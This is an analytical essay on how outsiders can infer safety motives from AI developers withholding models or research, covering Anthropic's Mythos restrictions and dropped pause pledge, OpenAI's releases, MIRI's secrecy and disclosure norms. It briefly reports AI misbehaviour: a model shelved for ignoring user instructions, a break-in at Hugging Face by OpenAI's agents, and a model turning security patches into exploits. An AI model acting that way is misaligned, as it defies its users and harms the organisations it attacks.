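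Since June, Anthropic has mostly withheld functions rather than whole models. Ordinary customers can buy Fable, while security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The company loses only the sales it would have made to people who fail the vetting or don't apply. This arrangement may protect the public as well as the April restriction did, but it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company indifferent to safety could adopt it and lose few sales.

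For a time, the US government also restricted access. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that a Trump administration directive blocked foreign nationals, including AISI, from using Mythos. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was unavailable, and later restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval. Any developer would have had to obey, so outsiders cannot judge from this period whether Anthropic is safety-oriented.

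### Withholding part of an answer

Developers can also withhold some of a model's ability within a single conversation. When Fable 5's safeguards pass a request to a less powerful model, the user receives a message. The user can then rephrase the question, complain, or apply for more access. Outsiders can also count how often harmless requests trigger the safeguards.

A developer could instead make the model give worse answers on certain subjects without telling anyone. This might stop an attacker from looking for a way around the safeguard, but honest users would waste time on bad advice and might never find out why. Secretly giving worse answers would be hard to defend for questions about building frontier AI, because many of the people asking would work for competitors. The developer might sincerely fear faster progress, but a company that only wanted to hinder its rivals would do the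 same.

Undisclosed limits, like other unannounced withholding, are good evidence of a safety orientation only where commercial motives are weak. If users discovered the limits and the developer then removed or disclosed them, that would also be weak evidence of its motives, since almost any company would respond to angry customers.

### OpenAI's restrictions

OpenAI made several comparable decisions in the autumn of 2026. The table applies the separation test to these decisions and Anthropic's, showing what a developer indifferent to safety would have done in each case.

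| What the developer withheld | What made withholding easier | What an indifferent developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April to June | Publicity, partners' fees, less risk of lawsuits | Possibly withhold |
| Mythos 5.2 without Fable's safeguards | Public sales of Fable, fees from vetted users | Probably withhold |
| GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions | Public sales of the rest of the model | Probably withhold |
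| GPT-6.1 Astra | Avoiding the sale of an unreliable product | Depends on how unreliable it was |
| The model behind OpenAI's October mathematics | Scientific credit without a release | Unclear without knowing why OpenAI withheld it |

OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a few testers but sold the rest of the model widely. Anthropic gave up more by keeping all of Mythos Preview off the general market. In November, OpenAI also began offering GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. In its published test results on simulated cyberattacks, Anthropic now lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%, although the scores come from different tasks. The two companies now compete to sell vetted access, so offering it is no longer much of a sacrifice.

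OpenAI's delay to Astra's development and release is probably better evidence of a safety orientation than limiting access, because OpenAI could not make up for the delay by selling the model to vetted customers before it was ready. But the delay also helped OpenAI avoid blame for an attack, whether by a user or by the model itself.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving its release after alignment tests. This could be a larger sacrifice than restricting a few functions. But customers also dislike a model that ignores their instructions, so a company interested only in profit might have shelved it too. The decision would be stronger evidence that OpenAI cares about safety if the model had failed in ways that few customers would notice, because a company indifferent to safety would then have released it.

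The mathematics that OpenAI published in October came from a model it had not released. As with the Mythos system card, outsiders got evidence of ability without access, but here mathematicians could check the proofs without OpenAI's permission because they didn't need the model to do so. A correct proof shows that the model is capable, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous or rule out that OpenAI withheld it because it was unfinished or too expensive to run. Publishing the results also earns OpenAI scientific credit, so it has less to lose by delaying release, whatever its reason.

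## How later conduct changes what the withholding meant

Anthropic withheld Claude in 2022 and restricted Mythos Preview in 2026. In between, it began selling models that competed with the best available, and it dropped a written promise to pause. These decisions can't change what its leaders wanted in 2022, but an outsider who took the first delay as evidence of a safety orientation has to decide whether to still give it as much weight.

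### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

Unlike Spence's job applicants, an AI developer makes the same kind of decision often enough to build a reputation. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the standard model of reputation in such repeated decisions. A chain store faces a possible rival in one town after another. Fighting a rival with low prices loses the store money, so an ordinary store would rather share the town. But the rivals think there is a small chance that the store is a tough one that always fights. An ordinary store therefore has reason to fight in the early towns, because giving way once would reveal that it isn't tough and encourage all the later rivals to enter. In the last few towns, it has few rivals left to deter, so it starts to give way.

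A small doubt is enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose there are 20 towns, a rival would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a fight, and keeping a rival out is worth more to the store than a fight costs it. If rivals put the chance of a tough store at 1%, they stay out of the first 14 towns, and the two kinds of store look the same in those towns.

The stakes are the same in every town, but for AI developers they tend to grow. Suppose a developer indifferent to safety would gain 30 by releasing its first model but lose trust worth 50 among recruits and regulators, so it withholds the model. A few years later it has a model worth 500, and the trust is still worth 50, so it releases the model. A safety-oriented developer that values the avoided harm at 100 each time makes the same two choices, because 100 + 50 is more than 30 but less than 500. Only a developer that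 values the avoided harm at 450 or more withholds the second model. Withholding the first model is therefore weak evidence of what a developer will do when the stakes are higher, and releasing the second doesn't show that it never cared about safety.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Some people believed Anthropic had a policy of building the strongest models it could for research but never selling anything better than its competitors already offered. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, thought after talking to Amodei that this was a commitment. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left the same impression, and thought the first two versions of Claude had fitted the policy. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same understanding.

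Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the company had intended to avoid advancing the state of the art. One employee, who had studied its strategy before joining, never had that impression and thought Anthropic only meant to consider carefully when to release models. Others said that holding back had been a priority for a while but never an explicit commitment. A commenter reported that another employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022, but the first employee thought this misdescribed what the colleague had said.

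The written record is limited. In 2023 Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it did not want to speed up capabilities progress, but it didn't set a rule about releases there. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had done a lot to stay on the frontier, but he said on another podcast that it shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other companies. In a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern pointed out that a company could gain such a lead without selling its best model. Others doubted that investors would put billions into a company that didn't sell its best model.

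### The launch of Claude 3

In March 2024, Anthropic launched the Claude 3 models and presented the largest, Opus, as better than its competitors. Critics argued that Anthropic had misled people either way. If Opus was better, the company had broken with the policy it had let people believe in, and if not, its marketing was wrong. Defenders replied that Opus barely improved on GPT-4, which was already a year old, except on a test of difficult science questions. One defender thought the launch was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner.

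The launch is consistent with the reason Amodei later gave for the 2022 delay, which was to avoid starting a race, because the race was already under way by 2024. It is harder to reconcile with what Moskovitz and Gwern remembered, though the model's lead over GPT-4 was small enough to dispute. Anthropic clearly wasn't following a policy of selling only the second-best model by June 2026, when Fable 5 went on general sale at the top of an industry ranking.

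The argument then turned to who was responsible for the misunderstanding. One defender suggested that people worried about AI tend to mistake passing remarks for firm promises, and then feel betrayed. A critic answered that several very different people had made the same mistake over several years, and that it had helped Anthropic, which never corrected it. The critic's point is fair, but it doesn't establish that Amodei meant to deceive anyone, since he may have been sincerely describing a plan to people who badly wanted to hear a promise.

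### Intentions, assurances and commitments

An outsider can avoid part of this dispute by asking what Anthropic would have lost by changing course.

| Kind of statement | Example from Anthropic | Who can object if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Not wanting to speed up capabilities progress | Anyone, but nobody was promised anything |
| Private assurance | What Moskovitz and Gwern say they understood | The people who heard it, who can't prove the wording |
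| Public commitment | The 2023 pledge to pause | Anyone who can read the document |

Suppose a developer would gain 100 by releasing a model, but would lose 200 in recruits, customers and goodwill if everyone could see that the release broke a promise. If it had publicly committed to withholding the model, it would not release it. If it had only given a private assurance, the listeners might have a one in ten chance of convincing anyone else that it had broken its word, so it would expect to lose only 20 and would release the model. It would also release the model if it had only stated an intention to withhold it, because it would lose almost nothing by changing its mind.

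Even a public commitment won't keep a developer from releasing a model if the developer can revise the commitment with little penalty. If outsiders treat an openly announced revision as much less serious than a breach, and the developer loses only 60 by revising, it will revise the commitment and then release the model.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made its clearest public commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the required safeguards. It added in a footnote that catastrophic risks from other companies' language models would not make such risks acceptable in its own.

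Anthropic called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government. An employee defended such policies in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it warned that this was an early version and that its board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

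Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In it, Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. The company still promises, in two situations, to delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

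- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust have to approve it.

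### Why Anthropic dropped it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the old policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. And some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement, since the research organisation RAND had found that the strictest standard for protecting model weights was not currently achievable.

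Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its own, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He didn't believe Anthropic could meet the requirements for those thresholds in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something that slowed it about as much. He also thought it would be easier to report risks honestly if admitting a danger did not oblige the company to stop.

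This sequence looks a lot like the one Kreps and Wilson describe. Anthropic kept its promise while that was manageable, as with the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in May 2025, and dropped it before it became very burdensome. Version 3.0 also took effect on the day Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, although Karnofsky denied that high risk from existing systems had prompted the change. But a sincere company that had promised too much would have followed the same sequence, because it would discover the problem only as the most demanding requirements came closer.

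Critics were less charitable. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and showing that it was "open for business". Futurism compared the company to OpenAI, which had also begun with high principles. Under Karnofsky's post, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Another pointed out that both Amodei and Karnofsky stood to profit when Anthropic went public.

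Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that the original had sounded too much like a unilateral promise. If he is right about the wording, the pledge constrained Anthropic less than many people thought. It still had some effect, because the company built safeguards it might otherwise have neglected and had to explain publicly why it was dropping the pledge, which it never did for the Claude 3 launch.

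### Whether pausing alone would help

Anthropic mainly argues that a developer that pauses alone doesn't stop the danger. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer study the most capable models. Karnofsky added that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money. He also thought a company's call for everyone to slow down is more persuasive when the company looks able to win the race.

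The argument is plausible when rivals are only a few months behind. But any company in a race can use it, including one that cares only about winning, so making the argument is poor evidence of a safety orientation. Anthropic also knew about the problem in 2023, when it wrote the footnote about other companies' models. One commenter objected that a cautious developer stops being cautious once it matches the speed of an incautious one. Karnofsky accepted that pausing alone might sometimes be right, for example as a credible warning, but he didn't think Anthropic could specify the circumstances well enough to commit to it.

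The more persuasive an outsider finds this argument, the more the 2022 delay still counts. Suppose the outsider began with even odds that Anthropic was strongly safety-oriented and gave the delay a likelihood ratio of 2, which raised the probability to 67%. If a strongly safety-oriented company had a 40% chance of dropping the pledge and an indifferent one had an 80% chance, then dropping it has a likelihood ratio of one half, and the probability falls back to 50%. If pausing alone is futile, both companies would have been equally likely to drop the pledge, and the probability stays at 67%.

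### Telling drift from adaptation

Anthropic's values may have stayed the same while its circumstances changed. Suppose its leaders would accept a loss of up to 600 units to prevent a particular harm, and withholding a model would lose them 200. If withholding is certain to prevent the harm, they withhold. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway, withholding is worth only 60 to them, so they release the model even though they care about the harm as much as before. Their values would have changed if the 600 itself had shrunk, perhaps because the company had hired different people or had more money at stake.

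Advance notice would help outsiders tell these apart, because a developer adapting to new circumstances can explain the change before benefiting from it. Anthropic explained version 3.0 before it reached the levels it considered unachievable. However, it published the new version on the day it took effect, and the policy still doesn't require earlier notice. The company gave no comparable explanation with Claude 3. According to one critic, it also didn't openly acknowledge dropping another promise from 2023, to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined.

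Criteria published beforehand would be even better evidence, since a company can't easily fit them to a decision it hasn't yet faced. Karnofsky wrote that he had a private document on when a unilateral pause would be called for and might adapt it for publication. The two remaining promises to delay are public, but they depend on terms such as "significant lead" and "strong evidence", which Anthropic interprets for itself.

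Anthropic still accepts some limits and outside scrutiny voluntarily, which counts in its favour. It restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after dropping the pledge, although its policy didn't require this. In February it was already trying out external reviews of its Risk Reports, which the new policy did not yet require for its current models. A company that had stopped caring about safety would have had less reason to do either, although both decisions may have had commercial advantages.

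The clearest test would be how Anthropic behaves when it is well ahead. If competition made the company give up the pledge, it should become more willing to wait whenever it has such a lead. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and version 3.4, from July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. If Anthropic gained a clear lead with a highly capable model and released it without a strong argument that the risk was contained, it could no longer blame competition for its decision not to wait.

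## What outside scrutiny loses

Outsiders can argue about whether Anthropic was right to drop its pledge because they can read both versions of the policy. They have much less evidence when an organisation withholds its research. Published papers let other researchers find mistakes and let funders compare groups. Over several years, they also show whether a researcher tends to choose problems that turn out to matter.

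MIRI's donors lost most of this in November 2018, when MIRI began keeping its new results private by default. Their reaction is unusually well documented because MIRI's largest funder explained its grants publicly and an independent reviewer compared AI safety charities every year.

### What Open Philanthropy learned by reading

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed them, and it commissioned further reviews from eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

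Most reviewers thought MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper stood out. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

One of the five results was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Dewey and Paul Christiano, the adviser who tended to be most optimistic about MIRI, reviewed it. Once the work was public, a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very positively. In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of this review. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. Most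 of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

Outside review first held MIRI's funding down and later helped raise it. Dewey and Christiano's confidential reading had not been enough to raise the funding.

### The reviewer who stopped giving

Small donors could consult *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* by Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. It continued a series begun in 2016 that reviewed AI safety organisations' research for potential donors, mainly by comparing each group's research output with its budget.

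MIRI was already hard to assess from the outside in 2017. It told a reviewer that unfinished work on a research forum was one of its main achievements, but the reviewer gave credit only for finished papers. By that measure, 2017 looked like a weaker year than 2016, but including the forum posts might have shown that MIRI's research was speeding up.

A year later, the reviewer found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from a few pieces such as the "Embedded Agency" series. The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years and thought highly of its earlier work, but decided not to give that year because MIRI disclosed so little and also had a large budget and reserves. The money went to other organisations, including a research centre at UC Berkeley whose published work had impressed the reviewer.

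The reviewer accepted that AI safety work might require secrecy, but saw a problem for donors. Funding anyone who claims to have important secrets will attract charlatans, but refusing will encourage researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. MIRI might have had valuable results, or it might have produced nothing publishable and enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets.

The reviewer's opinion had hardly changed by 2019. MIRI had admitted that its progress was slower than expected, but the reviewer gave this little weight, arguing that such reports mostly reflect an organisation's optimism or salesmanship. One commenter replied that a fairly negative report was not an obvious sales pitch. The commenter seems to have been right, since MIRI's leaders largely gave up on the research a year later.

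### Larger grants with less to read

Open Philanthropy kept giving after MIRI stopped publishing most of its work.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Main basis that Open Philanthropy gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Review of five results, and MIRI's earlier contributions to the field |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Outside praise for logical induction |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Earlier reasoning, with a committee setting the amount |
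| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | Earlier reasoning, with a committee setting the amount |

The 2019 grant came three months after MIRI announced its rule, and the grant total includes money added that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says the funder saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same explanation in 2020. Neither statement discusses MIRI's secrecy or mentions a confidential review of its unpublished research.

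Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the grant amounts were set. Staff and "trusted outside advisors" read and discussed material the organisations submitted, then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. MIRI's submission may have included unpublished research, but outsiders have no way to tell. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it thought it was providing less oversight and vetting than it ideally would, and that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations had been deeper than they were.

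The grants grew as MIRI's own spending rose, so their growth doesn't mean that secrecy made MIRI more attractive. MIRI's budget rose from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $6 million in 2019. In 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI (2020), the new grant and the rest of the previous one would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, a slightly larger share.

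This is harder to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's 2016 statement that it would probably not keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable. Logical induction provided a stronger case in 2017. The later explanations contain no new evidence of that kind, although by 2020 MIRI had spent three years on a different line of research.

### What donors used instead

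When Khlaaf complained about missing data on Mythos Preview, outsiders could at least look at AISI's tests. MIRI's donors had no comparable tests, so they had to rely on other evidence.

A track record is the most obvious substitute. It favours older organisations, as the reviewer acknowledged, and it goes out of date. MIRI's public record came mostly from mathematics, while its new programme involved a lot of software engineering. A donor who admired logical induction had some reason to think MIRI's staff were able, but much less reason to think the new programme would work.

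Some people relied on personal trust. The commenter who defended MIRI's self-report didn't worry that it would abuse secrecy, and expected that its researchers were "largely chugging along". People who know an organisation's staff may well have good evidence of their honesty, but they are also more likely to share the staff's assumptions, including any mistaken ones. A stranger with an equally good project can't rely on the same trust. The reviewer thought that many funders already favoured projects in the San Francisco Bay Area, where MIRI is based, too much. Relying on personal trust would presumably add to that bias.

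However, insiders do not always give their friends the benefit of the doubt. The reviewer had been a summer fellow at MIRI and had friends there, but declined to donate.

The reputation of the staff is weaker evidence. The reviewer noted that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. But talented groups working in isolation have sometimes spent years on pointless projects. Judging by reputation also favours people who were known before the secrecy began, because a new researcher at a closed organisation has little chance to build a reputation.

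Finally, small donors can follow a large one. The reviewer noted in 2017 that anyone who trusted Open Philanthropy's process might treat its grant as a sign of quality. If 50 donors do this, MIRI appears to have 51 independent supporters, but only one has assessed it. The error would be worse if the 50 also overestimated how closely Open Philanthropy had looked, as Open Philanthropy feared.

The reviewer suggested a better version of this arrangement, in which major donors would read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. The reviewer added that if MIRI was doing this, it had not disclosed it.

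### Working where colleagues can't ask

MIRI expected its researchers to think more freely in private, but secrecy can also stop them from talking to one another. In a 2021 LessWrong post, Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, recalled that MIRI told researchers not to ask what their colleagues were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

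Taylor's post is one person's account of the period before the 2018 announcement, written years afterwards. It also compared MIRI with another organisation, Leverage Research, and some of those who replied rejected the comparison. But even if everyone involved meant well, the practice she described could delay introductions between researchers, because an executive would first have to notice that their problems were related, and a colleague might have noticed sooner.

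A MIRI-funded researcher gave a more favourable first-person account in 2019, writing that the policy had no direct effect on them. They published the vast majority of their work, and usually dropped a line of research if it seemed likely to increase risk. This account shows that the policy left some people a good deal of freedom, but it doesn't show what working on the closed programme was like.

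With fewer outside readers, mistakes can also last longer. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that a supervised graduate student would be substantially more productive than an unsupervised one, and critics outside an organisation can do some of a supervisor's work. A commenter on Bensinger's post about MIRI's new policy cited a NASA practice of having three teams build the same software separately, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. AI safety groups could similarly catch one another's oversights, but only if they could compare their work.

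MIRI seems to have been somewhat isolated even in its public research. Two academic philosophers criticised its theory of rational choice in 2019. The reviewer thought that most of their objections failed, but that they had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking. The reviewer suspected that secrecy had made this isolation worse. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted one of its papers on the subject.

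Someone who worked on MIRI's closed programme from 2017 to 2020 would have left with three years of research they could not show a new employer. A reference from MIRI might be enough for another AI safety group whose managers knew Soares, but a university hiring committee would want papers. The longer a researcher stays, the more their career depends on people who trust MIRI, which may make it harder to leave or criticise the organisation.

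Another reader of Bensinger's post noted that students use MIRI's published work to test whether they can work in the field, and may spend years thinking about its problems before they apply. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes on anything it was confident was safe, since dedicated students would read them despite their roughness.

### How much could outsiders have judged?

All of this depends on outsiders being able to recognise good research, and MIRI had reasons to doubt that they could. Before the 2016 review, it predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their lukewarm verdict was weak evidence of the research's quality. Open Philanthropy also had trouble finding qualified reviewers, and got only one outside academic for the most technical paper.

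How much donors lose when a group withholds its research depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose that four in ten research groups are doing valuable work, and that reviewers judge any group correctly 80% of the time. A donor who funds only groups with good reviews will pick a valuable one 73% of the time, compared with 40% for a donor who chooses blindly. But if the reviewers are right only 55% of the time, reading their reviews raises the donor's chances to 45%. If reviews of half-formed ideas are that unreliable, a group that stops publishing such ideas may be depriving donors of very little.

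Publication also exposes mistakes only if somebody reads the paper and is willing to object. The reviewer complained that most of the field ignored poor work, and recalled admiring a paper and learning only by chance that people they respected thought little of it. The commenter who trusted MIRI argued that its work had received hardly any more checking when it published openly. MIRI had once prepared a stack of formal papers for a conference, and almost nobody built on them. The few outsiders who engaged mostly said they couldn't see why the approach would work.

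These are good reasons not to exaggerate what MIRI's donors lost, but logical induction counts against the strongest version of the argument. An outsider did recognise the quality of that work, and the recognition was worth a lot of money to MIRI. The argument also applies better to the first year of a project than to the third, by which time the researchers should have something that others can assess.

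A donor could also judge MIRI on its public work alone, as the researcher it funded suggested. Dividing the value of that work by the whole budget gives a minimum for what each dollar bought, provided the hidden research did no harm. But the true figure may be far higher, and a donor who relied on the minimum would penalise an organisation that was right to keep its best work secret.

### Which of these losses can be measured

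Donation records could show whether small donors gave less to MIRI after November 2018, compared with similar charities that kept publishing. The effect of withholding research would be hard to isolate because MIRI's reserves and large grants also gave people reasons to donate elsewhere.

The claim that outsiders can't judge early work is easier to test. Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three of the papers it assessed in 2016. Researchers who haven't seen those reviews could now rate how useful each paper turned out to be, and someone could compare their ratings with the reviews. Three papers are too few to settle the question, but other funders also have old reviews.

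Former staff could say how often they discussed their research with colleagues and whether they had trouble finding work afterwards. The people most harmed might be the least willing to answer, especially if they still needed references from MIRI. The effect of withholding research on mistakes is the hardest to measure. If MIRI released its notes from the abandoned programme, outsiders could look for errors that they would have caught at the time, but they would be judging the work already knowing that the programme had failed.

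## Effects on the progress of safety and capabilities research

Withholding research can slow other researchers and people defending against misuse, because the results they need may not be available anywhere else. They have fewer alternatives than donors, who can give to a different group when one stops publishing. Withholding can also slow attackers and rival developers. These effects are much the same whether or not the organisation is safety-oriented.

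### Who gains more from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* compares how much a publication helps people who would misuse it with how much it helps people trying to prevent misuse. Attackers gain little if they could have found the result unaided, or if they lack the skill or money to use it. They gain the most when they can apply the result but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

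Who benefits most depends on what the developer releases. A strong new insight matters most to capable groups that would otherwise have narrowly missed it. Code matters more to less skilled people, since experts can often rewrite it from the paper, and model weights matter most to people who can't pay for training. MIRI's unpublished ideas would therefore mainly have helped well-equipped AI laboratories, while the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI withheld would have helped anyone without $50,000 to spend on computing.

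A published result helps defenders protect people only if they can understand and use it and didn't already know about the danger. Somebody then has to look for a fix, an effective fix has to exist, and it has to reach the people at risk. A website's operator can protect all its users by changing its code, but fixing a flaw in a common type of lock may require thousands of building owners to act.

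Shevlane and Dafoe consider only how publishing affects security, not its ordinary benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Those benefits might make a paper worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Why software norms may not fit AI

AI researchers have borrowed from computer security the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, along with the arguments for keeping the delay short. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students behind OpenGPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before going public, whereas OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for several months.

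Publishing security flaws works well for software because makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, since finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

In some other fields, publication does less to help defenders. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge can help someone make a bomb but not build a better shelter.

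Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the developers of the text generator GROVER discarded the generated articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the developers retrained the detector on many of them.

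Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. In 2020, when they wrote, the main worries were fake text and fake voices. In 2026, Anthropic worried that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws, which software makers can patch. Computer security's disclosure norm might therefore suit models like this better than it suited GPT-2.

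However, AI may be weakening the norm for software itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Publishing a fix early is risky if an attacker with little expertise can exploit it faster than the maker can deliver it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the AI model extends the Goldilocks zone to less skilled attackers.

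Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to help defend against the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replied that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals.

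### Openness and the race between developers

Publishing research can also make competition between developers closer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. If the leader needs six months to make an otherwise finished powerful system safe, it can take that time and stay ahead with a lead of a year, but with a lead of two months it would fall behind a less careful rival. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

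By this argument, withholding capabilities research could make a later pause easier. That helps only if the leading developer would use its lead to be careful, so here the effect of withholding depends partly on motive. The leads may also be too short. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are a few months apart, which would not cover Bostrom's six months.

Bostrom also saw benefits in openness, which makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI and lets outsiders work on safety. Outsiders might speed up capabilities just as much, but he suspected that safety research had more to gain from them. Developers get less objective feedback on whether a system is safe than on what it can do, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety because they don't profit from the product.

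He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. He was more doubtful about publishing algorithms and code. He thought this did less harm while advanced AI was still far off, because most ideas would spread before the final stage anyway. A developer could start open and close later, but if it reserves the right to do so, it can't use its openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

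### How long a delay is worthwhile

A simple calculation can combine some of these effects. Suppose a developer withholds a result for T months. Withholding avoids harm worth h per month, but only until others independently produce the result after L months, the replication lag. Defenders also lose b per month for as long as the developer withholds the result.

Net benefit = h × (the smaller of T and L) − b × T

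With invented values of 5 for h, 3 for b and 4 for L, the results are as follows.

| Months withheld | Harm avoided | Loss to defenders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | +2 |
| 7 | 20 | 21 | −1 |

The net benefit rises by 2 a month until others catch up, then falls by 3 a month. If b were larger than h, any delay would do more harm than good.

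The developer won't know in advance how many months others will take to catch up (L). If L is equally likely to be 4 or 7, a fixed delay of four months brings +8 either way, while a fixed delay of seven months brings either −1 or +14, an average of 6.5. Releasing the result as soon as others catch up brings an average of 11, but the developer has to notice that they have, and a criminal group that had replicated the result would keep quiet.

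Restricted access can reduce b by giving the result to some defenders early. If b falls from 3 to 1, the net benefit of a seven-month delay rises from −1 to +13. The benefit may be larger if defenders use the time to make lasting repairs, because under the formula all protection ends when others catch up.

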